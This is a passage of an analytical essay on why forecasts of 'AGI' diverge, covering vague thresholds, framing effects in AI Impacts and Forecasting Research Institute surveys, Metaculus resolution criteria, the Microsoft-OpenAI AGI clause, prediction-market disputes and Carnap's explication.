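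Random choices can also add up to a guaranteed loss. Ines might buy the ticket for 60 cents using the 90 threshold, then sell it for 30 cents using the 95 threshold, losing 30 cents. No single threshold justifies both trades. Williams's remedy is that once Ines makes a choice that only some thresholds justify, she drops the others, and her later choices have to fit the thresholds that remain.

Adam Elga found a problem with this. Suppose Alpha is offered a few extra dollars, worth 1 on his scale, to make the same decision five minutes later. He knows that he will then choose at random. If he is Omega, waiting is worth 56 on average, less than the 100 he would get by investing now. If he isn't, waiting is worth −94 on average, less than the −90 he would get by refusing to invest now. So on both sharpenings, he should turn down the money. Williams thinks Alpha should take it. One of his replies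 is that Alpha can decide now what he will do later, but Williams admits that this won't work in general, because nobody can plan for every contingency.

In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Sarah Moss also criticises Williams's theory and proposes alternatives. She argues that no rule of rationality is essentially about how a person's states at different times fit together. If Moss is right, having once acted on a threshold of 90 doesn't by itself make it irrational for Ines to act on 95 later. But if Ines has promised Paul to use 90, she has an ordinary reason to keep to it.

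The comparison with Alpha is limited. He values his own survival for its own sake, but few people have a similar reason to care whether a machine counts as "AGI". Bacon holds that it is irrational to prefer one outcome to another if they are the same in every precise respect. This is controversial for things many people value for their own sake, such as happiness, but it seems right for AGI. A finance minister who worries about job losses needs to know how likely machines are to do 80 percent of professional tasks. Once she knows that, a probability for "AGI" doesn't help her decide what to do, unless a law or contract uses the word.

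### What a forecaster should publish

A forecaster can avoid most of these disputes by publishing her credences about X and saying which threshold she uses for "AGI". In the example, she could write: "I give a 35 percent chance that the best system at the end of 2030 will reliably do at least 90 percent of professional tasks, which is what I mean by AGI. I give a 60 percent chance that it will do at least 80 percent of them, and a 20 percent chance that it will do at least 95 percent." The epistemicist, Field and Smith can all work out their own figures from this, given the weights. A reader who uses the word more loosely, and weights the 80, 90 and 95 percent thresholds at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, gets 0.30 + 0.105 + 0.04 = 0.445.

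A single number leaves out too much to replace the separate credences. Suppose another forecaster gives credences of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.30 to X reaching 80, 90 and 95. With the original weights, her credence in AGI is 0.09 + 0.175 + 0.09 = 0.355, the same as the first forecaster's. But her credence in a machine that does 95 percent of the tasks is 1.5 times the first forecaster's, and a hospital manager who wants to leave a machine unsupervised would care about that difference. Surveys that ask about several definitions give readers some of this information, though usually from different questions and not from one scale.

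The three credences are also easier to check. If X is 92, the events she gave 0.60 and 0.35 happened and the one she gave 0.20 didn't, however anyone interprets the word.

The forecaster should publish more than three points if she can, because with only three, a reader whose threshold is 85 can tell only that her credence is between 0.35 and 0.60. She also needs to publish the list of tasks and the standard for "reliably", because readers can't interpret X without them. If she expects breadth and reliability to improve at different rates, she should forecast them separately, so that readers who combine them differently can still use her numbers.

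## How wording changes forecasts

Most published forecasts answer a single question instead of giving probabilities for several thresholds, and readers then compare answers to different questions. Two forecasts can be far apart because the questions describe different events, or because people answer differently when the same question is worded differently.

The worked example suggests a way to tell these apart. The forecaster gives 0.35 to X reaching 90 and 0.20 to X reaching 95, which is consistent because 95 is harder to reach. If she had given 0.45 to X reaching 95, the difference between the thresholds couldn't explain the higher probability, since any system that does 95 percent of the tasks also does 90 percent. Similarly, if people expect the harder of two events to happen sooner, the meaning of the words can't be the reason.

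### Different thresholds

*Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) reports a survey, conducted at three AI conferences in 2018, that asked what share of paid human tasks machines could feasibly take over. The median answers were 21.5 percent at the time, 40 percent in five years and 60 percent in ten. The median respondent saw an even chance of automating 90 percent of tasks in 25 years and 99 percent in 50.

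Someone whose threshold for AGI is 60 percent would read this as a forecast of AGI in about 2028. At 90 percent the date is 2043, and at 99 percent it is 2068. The first and last dates are 40 years apart, but they come from the same people and are consistent.

The forecasting website Metaculus combines its users' predictions on two long-running questions about AGI. In July 2026 the median date was August 2028 for the first "weakly general" AI system, with about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the first "general" one, with about 1,900. The second question sets harder tests, including physical work by a robot, so it ought to have a later date. (Some of the four-year gap could also come from differences between the two groups of forecasters.)

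The earlier date has moved. In about July 2025, the combined forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had a median of 2 May 2027, with a 25 percent chance of a date before 28 December 2025 and a 25 percent chance of one after 9 May 2030. No such system appeared by the end of 2025, which ruled out the first 25 percent. If we spread the probability between May 2027 and May 2030 evenly, the median of the remaining forecast falls in November 2028. The passage of time could therefore explain the whole change, even if nobody had become more sceptical about AI.

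### Every task or every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of people who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the autumn 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents, about 15 percent of the researchers contacted.

One group of 1,714 people estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Another 774 people estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were asked to think about "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore cases like jury service, where being human is an advantage.

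The combined forecast reached 50 percent in 2047 for the first group and in 2116 for the second. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three estimates and averaged the curves, so these years aren't the median researcher's answers. Every edition of the survey has had a large gap. The first, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), had 352 respondents, whose combined forecast put full automation 122 years away. The latest appeared in September 2026 but used answers from December 2024, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report from Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, got 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them.

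| Survey | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do the work of every occupation too, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts also assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should have had similar opinions about AI.

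*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the RAND review from the first section, offers a simple explanation, which is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. But the question said the opposite. Grace and colleagues suspect that some of their respondents made the same mistake. (Language models wrote most of the review's first draft, so its slip may not tell us much about human readers, though RAND's researchers did check the text.)

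Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they mention other possibilities. Only the first group was told to assume that science continues without major disruption. The second group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over. Thinking of such a job first may well lead people to give a later date for all jobs.

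People may also think of physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", though the jobs that respondents named are some evidence against this. The most common categories were computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, and science, with 77.

If some respondents read the second question as being about adoption, the gap is partly due to how people interpreted the words. Quoting either date with its official definition is then risky, because respondents may have been forecasting something else. For example, a researcher who didn't consider plumbing when she read "every task" gave a date for an easier milestone than the one defined.

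AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* suggests combining the two questions and reporting a 20 percent chance by 2048, and an 80 percent chance by 2103, that machines could do all tasks or occupations. This makes sense if the two questions are about the same event, but otherwise the combined figure isn't a forecast of either event. Readers who know only the headline "50 percent by 2047" may be surprised by how much less confident the combined forecast sounds.

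### Asking for a date or for a probability

The 2023 survey tested the effect of wording more cleanly, by keeping the definition the same and varying the question. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a development to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within a set number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For high-level machine intelligence, the forecast time to a 50 percent chance was 17 years with the first question and 34 years with the second.

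This can only be a framing effect, a change in people's answers caused by how a question is posed and not by its subject. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. Using only one format would have moved the headline date from 2047 to about 2040 or about 2057.

The combined date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is less than the framing effect. The shift still looks like a real change of opinion, because AI Impacts used both formats in both years. Even the slower format gave 34 years in 2023, less than the 37 years in the combined forecast of 2022.

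### Three questions about extinction

Grace and colleagues also asked for the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and left respondents to decide what "severe disempowerment" meant. Each respondent saw one of three wordings, assigned at random.

| What causes the outcome | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
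| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
| "Future AI advances", within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

The second wording describes a narrower event than the first, because it requires that people lose control of AI. The first also covers cases where AI destroys humanity while somebody is fully in control of it, for example in a war. The second probability should therefore be no higher than the first, but it was higher. The means differ by about 2.7 standard errors, so chance is an unlikely explanation, and the 2022 survey had the same two medians. Perhaps naming a cause makes the outcome easier to imagine.

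AI Impacts reasons in its *FAQ* that if the chance of extinction or a similar outcome is 5 percent within 100 years, it is presumably at least 5 percent for all time. By the same reasoning, a 10 percent chance of such an outcome through loss of control implies at least a 10 percent chance from AI in general, but the median answer to the general question was 5 percent. AI Impacts' claim that every wording had a median of at least 5 percent is better supported.

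Another question in the same survey makes the numbers look less stable. Respondents divided 100 percent among the possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence, from extremely good to extremely bad. They gave "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" a mean of 9 percent, well below the 16.2 percent for the general extinction question, although it seems to cover at least as many outcomes. Having to leave room for the good outcomes probably lowered the figure. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people saw example odds of other unlikely events.

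Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general question rose from 5 to 10 percent in December 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 percent. A headline saying that researchers' fear of extinction had doubled in a year would overstate the change. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median from 5 to 10. In 2023, a change of wording was enough to move it that far.

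Two surveys with almost the same wording may not be comparable either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey that asked the audience of an event at Harvard nearly the same question. Before the event, the median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. Most of the difference between the two surveys' results probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event, though the organisers also added the word "unimpeded" and gave people ranges to choose from.

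Sometimes forecasts differ because they are about different outcomes. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* reports that a panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. An earlier forecasting tournament had put the chance of human extinction from AI this century near 3 percent. The two results are compatible, because $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe for the panel.

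### AGI by majority vote

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict things, keeps a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with very good forecasting records). The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists estimated the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists.

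AGI here means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must do so on at least 90 percent of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that this majority would form before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80 percent, with a median of 2047. The experts' overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore only about 40 percent (0.80 × 0.50). Their conditional chance of AGI by 2065 was 75 percent, or about 60 percent overall, so the overall chance passes 50 percent in about 2057. These overall figures are approximate because they come from multiplying medians. AI Impacts' date of 2042 doesn't assume that the machines will arrive, so the comparable expert date is 2057 rather than 2050.

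A majority rule settles borderline cases by counting votes. If the weights in the worked example were shares of the panel, a majority would call a machine AGI once it did 90 percent of the tasks, and the forecaster's credence in AGI by 2030 would be 0.35. But she would have to predict how the panel would vote as well as what machines would be able to do. If the panel's standards rose as machines improved, a majority could first vote yes years after a machine had met the standards they held in 2026.

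The Forecasting Research Institute limits this problem by giving its panel a written definition and by comparing machines with how professionals performed in 2025. But in a footnote to its article, it describes the AGI question as one about a system that beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person in a field is much harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, so panellists who remember different versions could vote differently on the same machine.

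Readers can also mistake a forecast of votes for a forecast of events. In an earlier survey, the average expert expected 23 percent of the panel to say in 2030 that a "rapid" scenario of AI progress came closest to what had happened. The report first presented this as a 23 percent probability of the scenario. According to a comment on Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected it after a critic objected. The two claims are different, because an expert who is certain that exactly 23 percent of the panel will choose the scenario gives it no chance of winning a majority.

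### What a shared definition would settle

Some forecasts of AGI predict when machines will be able to do the work, others when organisations will use them, and others when society will be transformed. The *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* review is surely right that such differences lie behind many public arguments. But it also attributes its most striking number, the 69 years between AI Impacts' two dates, to a difference in definitions, and the definitions as written don't explain that gap.

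The definitions don't obviously explain why the Forecasting Research Institute's date is about 15 years later than AI Impacts' date. AI Impacts' "every task" includes physical work, and machines have to be cheaper than people. The institute leaves out physical work and lets machines miss a tenth of the tasks and cost five times as much as people. Those conditions make its AGI easier to reach, but it is harder in other ways, since the system has to be on the market, beat very good professionals and convince a majority of the panel. The forecasters also differ. The institute's panel includes economists and policy researchers, whereas AI Impacts surveyed only people who publish AI research. The two dates aren't enough to work out how much each of these differences matters.

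Under a looser definition, researchers may say that AGI already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers, of whom 22.3 percent said that AGI already exists and another 24.3 percent expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. That requires much less than doing every occupation, which probably explains much of the difference from the 2050 forecast, though the sample was small.

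But those 103 researchers all had the same definition, and 3.9 percent of them thought AGI was impossible. AI Impacts' 2023 survey also gave all respondents one definition of high-level machine intelligence, and those who had been undergraduates in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others did. The RAND review likewise finds that people with similar training who work in the same organisation with the same data often reach very different conclusions.

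Some of the difference between forecasts must be real disagreement about AI, but some may come from people reading the same words differently. AI Impacts already tests its questions by having volunteers think aloud as they answer. It could also ask the same people about both tasks and occupations, show them any gap between their two dates, and ask which date they want to keep.

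## Resolution criteria, judges and disputes

Even when forecasters read a question the same way, someone later has to judge the outcome, and the rules for judging it can matter a great deal. In an Astral Codex Ten discussion of forecasting questions, one participant asked whether an "AI created song" could be one that people wrote and an AI sang, one that an AI drafted and people rewrote, or one with a couple of AI-made loops in the backing track. The participant's estimates ran from about 80 percent to 5 percent "depending on the judging criteria".

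To settle a forecast, people need a question, a criterion, a source of evidence, a judge and a way to appeal. Ines and Paul had only the question. The table shows how they could have supplied the rest in 2026.

| Part | What it does | Ines and Paul's version |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Names the event in a few words | "AGI by 2030" |
| Criterion | Gives the exact test for "yes" | X is 90 or more at the end of 2030 |
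| Source | Says where the evidence comes from | The published results of a named testing laboratory |
| Judge | Applies the criterion to the evidence | A friend with no money on the bet |
| Appeal | Says what happens if somebody objects | Two out of three named experts can overrule the friend |

People who quote a forecast often repeat only the question, but the other four parts decide who gets paid.

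### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts check whether a criterion is exact enough by imagining a clairvoyant who knows everything about the future that anyone could measure or read in a newspaper, but who has no judgement of her own. The criterion passes if she can say whether the event happened without asking what you meant. Ronald Howard's *Decision Analysis* (1988) calls this the "clarity test" and describes it as a check that "makes sure we know what we are talking about".

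"AGI by 2030" fails the clairvoyance test. The clairvoyant can see that X will be 92, but she has to ask what threshold counts as AGI. The test depends on her not using judgement, because a human expert would probably pick a reading and answer, and nobody would notice that the question was unclear. FutureSearch's *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up* gives the example "Will Waymo expand to London?" The driverless-taxi company could be said to expand when it issues a press release, gets a permit to test its cars or carries a paying passenger, and these may happen months apart.

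"X is 90 or more" passes only because the worked example has a fixed list of tasks and a fixed standard for "reliably". Nobody can foresee every complication, so it is probably enough to describe the outcomes that seem reasonably likely and check that the clairvoyant could classify each one.

Even when a question passes this test, forecasters may answer a different one. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, recalls asking forecasters whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium, a radioactive poison, in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some people with strong views read this as "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The best forecasters noticed that polonium could have got there in several ways, so they gave higher probabilities. According to Tetlock, the investigators did find evidence of it.

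### Metaculus's four tests for "weakly general AI"

The Metaculus question about "weakly general AI" has unusually detailed criteria. A system has to do four things:

1. reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for programs that can pass as human in typed conversation;
2. score at least 90 percent on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which test common sense through pronouns (in "the piano wouldn't go through the door because it was too wide", the reader has to work out what "it" is);
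3. score as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
4. learn the old Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the normal controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play.

A single "unified" system has to do all of this, so its makers can't bundle a separate program for each test. The system should be able to explain its exam answers and report on its progress in the game. A demonstration or a "confident credible statement" by the developers is enough. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. The date that counts is the day somebody first described the system in public, even if the ruling comes much later.

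The question seems to have originally had a more ambitious title. An undated copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, uses the same four tests to define "an artificial general intelligence". It says that AGI is hard to define and that these tests set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than another Metaculus question about human-machine parity. By March 2023, the date of the copy in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), the title said "weakly general AI" and the definition said "AI system", but the tests had not changed. Metaculus still gives 18 January 2020 as the opening date, which suggests that it renamed the old question rather than opening a new one.

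Changing the name was fairer than changing the tests, because every existing forecast was still about the same event. But some people may have quoted the date as a forecast of AGI, when it was for something Metaculus now calls only weakly general.

### When the tests and the idea come apart

By 2025 an AI had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, so the SAT shouldn't be difficult for such a system. But the SAT test allows no more than nine SAT exams in the training data, and companies train language models on enormous collections of text that may well contain more. Although the limit was a sensible precaution against memorised answers, it could now disqualify a system that doesn't need to memorise them. Outsiders also can't easily check what was in the training data.

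According to *On the Loebner Silver Prize a Turing test*, the organisers held the Loebner Prize for the last time in 2019, in a format without judges. In September 2021 somebody nevertheless opened the Metaculus question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021). Five people made forecasts, with a median of July 2031, before Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous" on 27 October. The question about weakly general AI avoids this problem because it requires only a test "of the type" that would win the prize, but someone now has to organise such a test and decide whether it is similar enough.

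In the 2018 final, each of four judges questioned a program and a person for 25 minutes, and a program had to fool at least two judges to win silver. A machine that nobody could tell from a human would fool each judge half the time, so its chance of fooling at least two of the four would be 11/16, or about 69 percent. It would win three contests in a row only about a third of the time. If "reliably" means winning nearly every time, the machine has to seem more human than the real people. Some machines may be able to do this. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, questioners picked GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 73 percent of games. At that rate it would fool at least two of four judges about 94 percent of the time, though those games lasted five minutes and the questioners weren't experts.

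A system can also fail by knowing too much, as Jones and Bergen's results suggested. Steve Worswick, whose chatbot won the bronze prize in 2018, gave the example of knowing the exact population of Norway. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber doubted the competition from the start, arguing in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1993) that it had no clear purpose and that its design prevented any useful outcome.

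The *Montezuma's Revenge* criterion requires a system to explore 24 rooms of the Atari game, so GPT-6 Astra's success at the unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 doesn't meet it. Developers have little reason to try such an old game, and the question could stay open because nobody did. It is also unclear whether Astra and the software that manages its memory count as one "unified" system.

People can think that a machine has met the idea behind a question without meeting its criteria. The software designer Andy Matuschak calls GPT-4 "a weak, slow, amnesiac AGI" because it does as well as a typical well-educated teenager on almost any short intellectual task, and he notes that Metaculus requires more of a weak AGI. A system could also meet a question's criteria without really being AGI. Metaculus has a stricter question about "general" AI, which includes a two-hour Turing test with images and audio,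 according to Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Traders on Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76 percent chance on a system meeting those criteria without really being AGI. This is very weak evidence, because there were only seven traders, they used play money, and the market's creator will settle it by whether he feels comfortable calling the system AGI.

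Replacing the tests with a vaguer standard doesn't help much. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* linked to the Metaculus question but would pay out only if "industry experts" agreed that weak AGI had arrived. One trader bet against it because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. Another commenter rejected the market's terms, saying that industry experts are biased. If a respected expert had declared weak AGI in December 2025 without mentioning Atari, traders would have had a good argument for either outcome.

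Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance, in which some questions that can be settled exactly may not matter, while others that obviously matter are hard to settle. They suggest using several measurable indicators, each closely linked to the outcome people care about but only loosely linked to one another. Metaculus's four tests fit this approach only partly. The Winograd schemas and the SAT are both written tests, so a machine that passes one probably has a good chance of passing the other, and the second pass adds little evidence.

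Karger and colleagues also propose "reciprocal scoring" for questions that nobody can settle for decades, if ever. Two teams of very accurate forecasters each predict the other team's median forecast and can get their scores within days. This rewards careful thought, but the scores don't show what the teams mean by "AGI". If both teams put the threshold at 80 percent of professional tasks, they could both answer 0.60 and get perfect scores, but their forecast would still mislead a reader whose threshold is 95 percent.

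### The AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft

Microsoft and OpenAI had far more at stake than forecasters do. From 2019, their partnership gave Microsoft commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until AGI was reached. OpenAI would therefore gain if AGI arrived early and Microsoft would gain if it arrived late, much as Ines gains from a low threshold and Paul from a high one.

OpenAI's charter explained that the company wanted such a clause so that AGI would benefit all of humanity rather than one investor. But the charter's definition fails the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant would still have to ask how to measure "most economically valuable work" and how autonomous a "highly autonomous" system must be.

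The reported agreement of 2023 replaced this with the $100 billion profit test, which at least gave the two companies a number, though it measured commercial success. The test left more room for argument than it seems to because, as Willison quotes the report, OpenAI's systems needed only the *ability* to generate the profits. An accountant could verify profits already earned, but judging that ability requires a forecast of prices, customers and competitors. OpenAI and Microsoft would have had reasons to prefer different forecasts.

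In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI could no longer end those rights early simply by announcing AGI, and a dispute couldn't extend them past 2030. But the panel still had to apply a definition, and in February 2026 the companies said only that the one in the contract hadn't changed. The panel would also have had nothing to verify if OpenAI had chosen not to declare AGI.

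Under the April 2026 agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft no longer need to decide whether AGI has been reached. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032, however far the technology advances, and that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, up to a fixed total. Applying these terms requires only a calendar and the accounts. According to The Decoder, the immediate reason for the change was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon, which Microsoft feared might break their existing contract. A dispute over the meaning of AGI doesn't seem to have been the cause.

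The new terms are much easier to enforce, but they no longer serve the original aim. Even if OpenAI builds a machine in 2028 that everyone calls AGI, Microsoft will keep its licence to OpenAI's models until 2032.

### Disputes in prediction markets

Traders in prediction markets often dispute the meaning of much simpler words than "AGI". *When prediction markets fail*, from the newsletter of the venture capital firm a16z crypto, describes a market that attracted more than $200 million in bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Zelensky appeared at a NATO summit in what the BBC and the *New York Post*, among others, called a suit, and the market at first resolved to "yes". Holders of the digital token UMA, who vote on disputed results, then changed the answer to "no".

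"Suit" has borderline cases, so a "no" wasn't necessarily dishonest. The bigger problem was that people who hold a lot of UMA tokens may vote on markets in which they have placed bets. Even if they vote honestly, the losers have little reason to believe that they did. Older markets have similar problems. Some financial contracts pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt, and committees of major market participants vote on whether a default has occurred. Critics have accused those committees of secrecy, conflicts of interest and inconsistent decisions.

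An exact criterion can also produce a silly result. One market on when a US government shutdown would end depended on when the Office of Personnel Management's website showed that the shutdown was over. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the website didn't change until the 13th, so traders who had correctly predicted the 12th lost. In a market on Venezuela's presidential election, traders had two sources to choose from. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. The rules needed to specify which source would prevail if they conflicted.

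a16z crypto proposes that a language model should be the judge. Whoever creates the market would publish the exact model and prompt beforehand, so that traders could see how it would decide. The model would have no money on the result, and traders could allow for its known mistakes. Applied to AGI, this would create something like the epistemicist's sharp line. If the model always gives the same answer to the same description, and switches from "no" to "yes" only once along the row of 1,001 systems, it has an exact boundary that nobody has written down. Unlike Williamson's line, though, traders could find this one by running the model. They might not want a company's model to rule on whether that company has built AGI.

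### Bets between people

When two people bet against each other, they can be their own judges. The Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* follows a public disagreement between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, over whether an AI would win gold by the end of 2025. Some traders discussed whether a new model would count if it did well on the previous year's problems. One thought it would not count under any reading of the question. Another thought the two men could decide as they liked, but would probably reject any model trained after that olympiad, because its training data could include the answers.

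This arrangement works only while the two bettors agree. In this case the contest's scoring largely settled the outcome. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that grades public predictions about AI, counts the prediction of an olympiad gold by 2025 as a "hit" because Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal. The bet between Marcus and Brundage will be harder to judge, since somebody may have to decide whether a book is good enough for a Pulitzer Prize.

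By 4 September 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its 11 forecasts, one as a hit and four as "missed". One of the misses was the forecast that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. To judge this forecast, even a clairvoyant would have to ask how many agents must join and what joining means. The website's editors have to choose a reading after the event, which is better than letting the speaker choose, but the speaker never agreed to their reading. One hit in five doesn't show how reliable AI forecasts are in general, because the website picks the "loudest" ones.

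### What a price measures

Suppose a ticket pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030, and the rules don't fix a threshold. The forecaster in the worked example gives a probability of 0.20 to a clear case of AGI, 0.40 to a borderline case and 0.40 to a clear case of no AGI. Assume that the judge gets the clear cases right, and let *q* be the probability that she says yes to a borderline one. If we ignore interest and risk, the fair price in dollars is the average payout:

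0.20 × 1 + 0.40 × *q* + 0.40 × 0 = 0.20 + 0.40*q*

| How the judge treats borderline cases | *q* | Fair price |
|---|---|---|
| Always says no | 0 | $0.20 |
| Says yes if X is 90 or more | 0.375 | $0.35 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | $0.40 |
| Always says yes | 1 | $0.60 |

(In the second row, 0.15 of the 0.40 probability of a borderline case belongs to values of X from 90 to 95, and 0.15 / 0.40 = 0.375.)

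So the forecaster's opinion about machines is compatible with any price from 20 to 60 cents. A more sceptical forecaster, who assigns a probability of only 0.10 to a clear case of AGI and 0.40 to a borderline case, will still pay 40 cents if she expects a generous judge and therefore sets *q* at 0.75.

News about the judge can move the price of a contract on AGI more than news about AI. If the probability of a clear case of AGI is 0.2, the probability of a borderline case is 0.4, and the judge has a probability *q* of 0.5 of counting a borderline case as AGI, a contract that pays $1 is priced at 40 cents (0.2 + 0.4 × 0.5). If a rumour that the judge is generous raises *q* to 0.6, the price rises to 44 cents. If instead a technical advance moves 0.05 of the probability from borderline cases to clear ones, the price rises to 42.5 cents (0.25 + 0.35 × 0.5).

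a16z crypto says that when the method of resolution is bad, prices reflect a mix of the event's actual probability and traders' beliefs about the ruling. The formula gives the same kind of mix with a perfectly honest judge. Unless the epistemicists are right, "AGI by 2030" has no actual probability, apart from any ruling, for the price to reveal.

Dishonest judges can also profit from borderline cases. If a group of voters can guarantee a "no" in every borderline case, they know that a ticket is worth 20 cents on the forecaster's credences. They can sell tickets at 40 cents to traders who expect a coin toss, for an average profit of 20 cents each. With a written threshold of 90 and a trustworthy source for X, an honest judge has nothing left to decide, and the fair price is 35 cents whichever honest judge rules.

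## Redefining AGI

A written threshold can settle a particular bet or contract, but everyone else still uses "AGI" loosely. Several groups have therefore proposed better definitions for general use. We can't judge these proposals only by whether they match current usage, because current usage is vague and varies from person to person.

### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described this kind of work in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950). He called it explication, the replacement of an inexact concept with a more exact one, and he set four requirements for the new concept:

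1. It should be similar to the old one, so that people can use it in most of the cases where they used the old one. Carnap allowed considerable differences.
2. It should be exact, with explicit rules for its use.
3. It should be fruitful, which means that it helps people to state many general laws.
4. It should be as simple as the other three requirements allow.

His example was the word "fish", which in everyday speech once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales. Zoologists replaced this with a narrower concept that excludes whales. Whales still met the old definition, but zoologists preferred the new concept because the animals it covers have far more in common, so anyone who learns that an animal is a fish in this sense can infer a good deal about its body. A good explication of "AGI" could likewise exclude some systems that people now call AGI, if the new concept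 let us infer more about what a machine can do.

P. F. Strawson objected in 1963 that replacing a vague term with a precise one changes the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. A worker who asks whether AGI will take her job might object in the same way if she is told only how an AI scored on memory tests.

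Carnap defended redefining everyday terms by comparing everyday language to a pocketknife, which is handy for many purposes, though some jobs need a special tool. His defense holds as long as the new definition does what somebody wanted it to do. People can also keep discussing the same subject when a word's meaning changes somewhat. A fisherman and a zoologist can argue about whether a bay has fewer fish than it used to, even if the fisherman counts porpoises as fish. But some redefinitions do change the subject, such as the $100 billion profit test for AGI in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. As Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Definition of AGI*, the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent.

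### Conceptual engineering

Philosophers now call the wider project of assessing and improving concepts "conceptual engineering". Sally Haslanger's 2000 paper on gender and race strongly influenced it. She asked what we want those concepts for, then looked for the ones that would best serve that purpose. Her purpose was to identify and fight injustice, so she defined women partly by their subordinate position in society, though she knew that most speakers don't use the word "woman" that way.

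Aguilera Briones lists four purposes for a concept of AGI: settling public claims that AGI has arrived, giving researchers a shared vocabulary, forecasting, and triggering precautions early. A single definition probably won't serve all four, because some false alarms are acceptable when a definition is meant to trigger precautions, but not when it ends a company's contractual rights.

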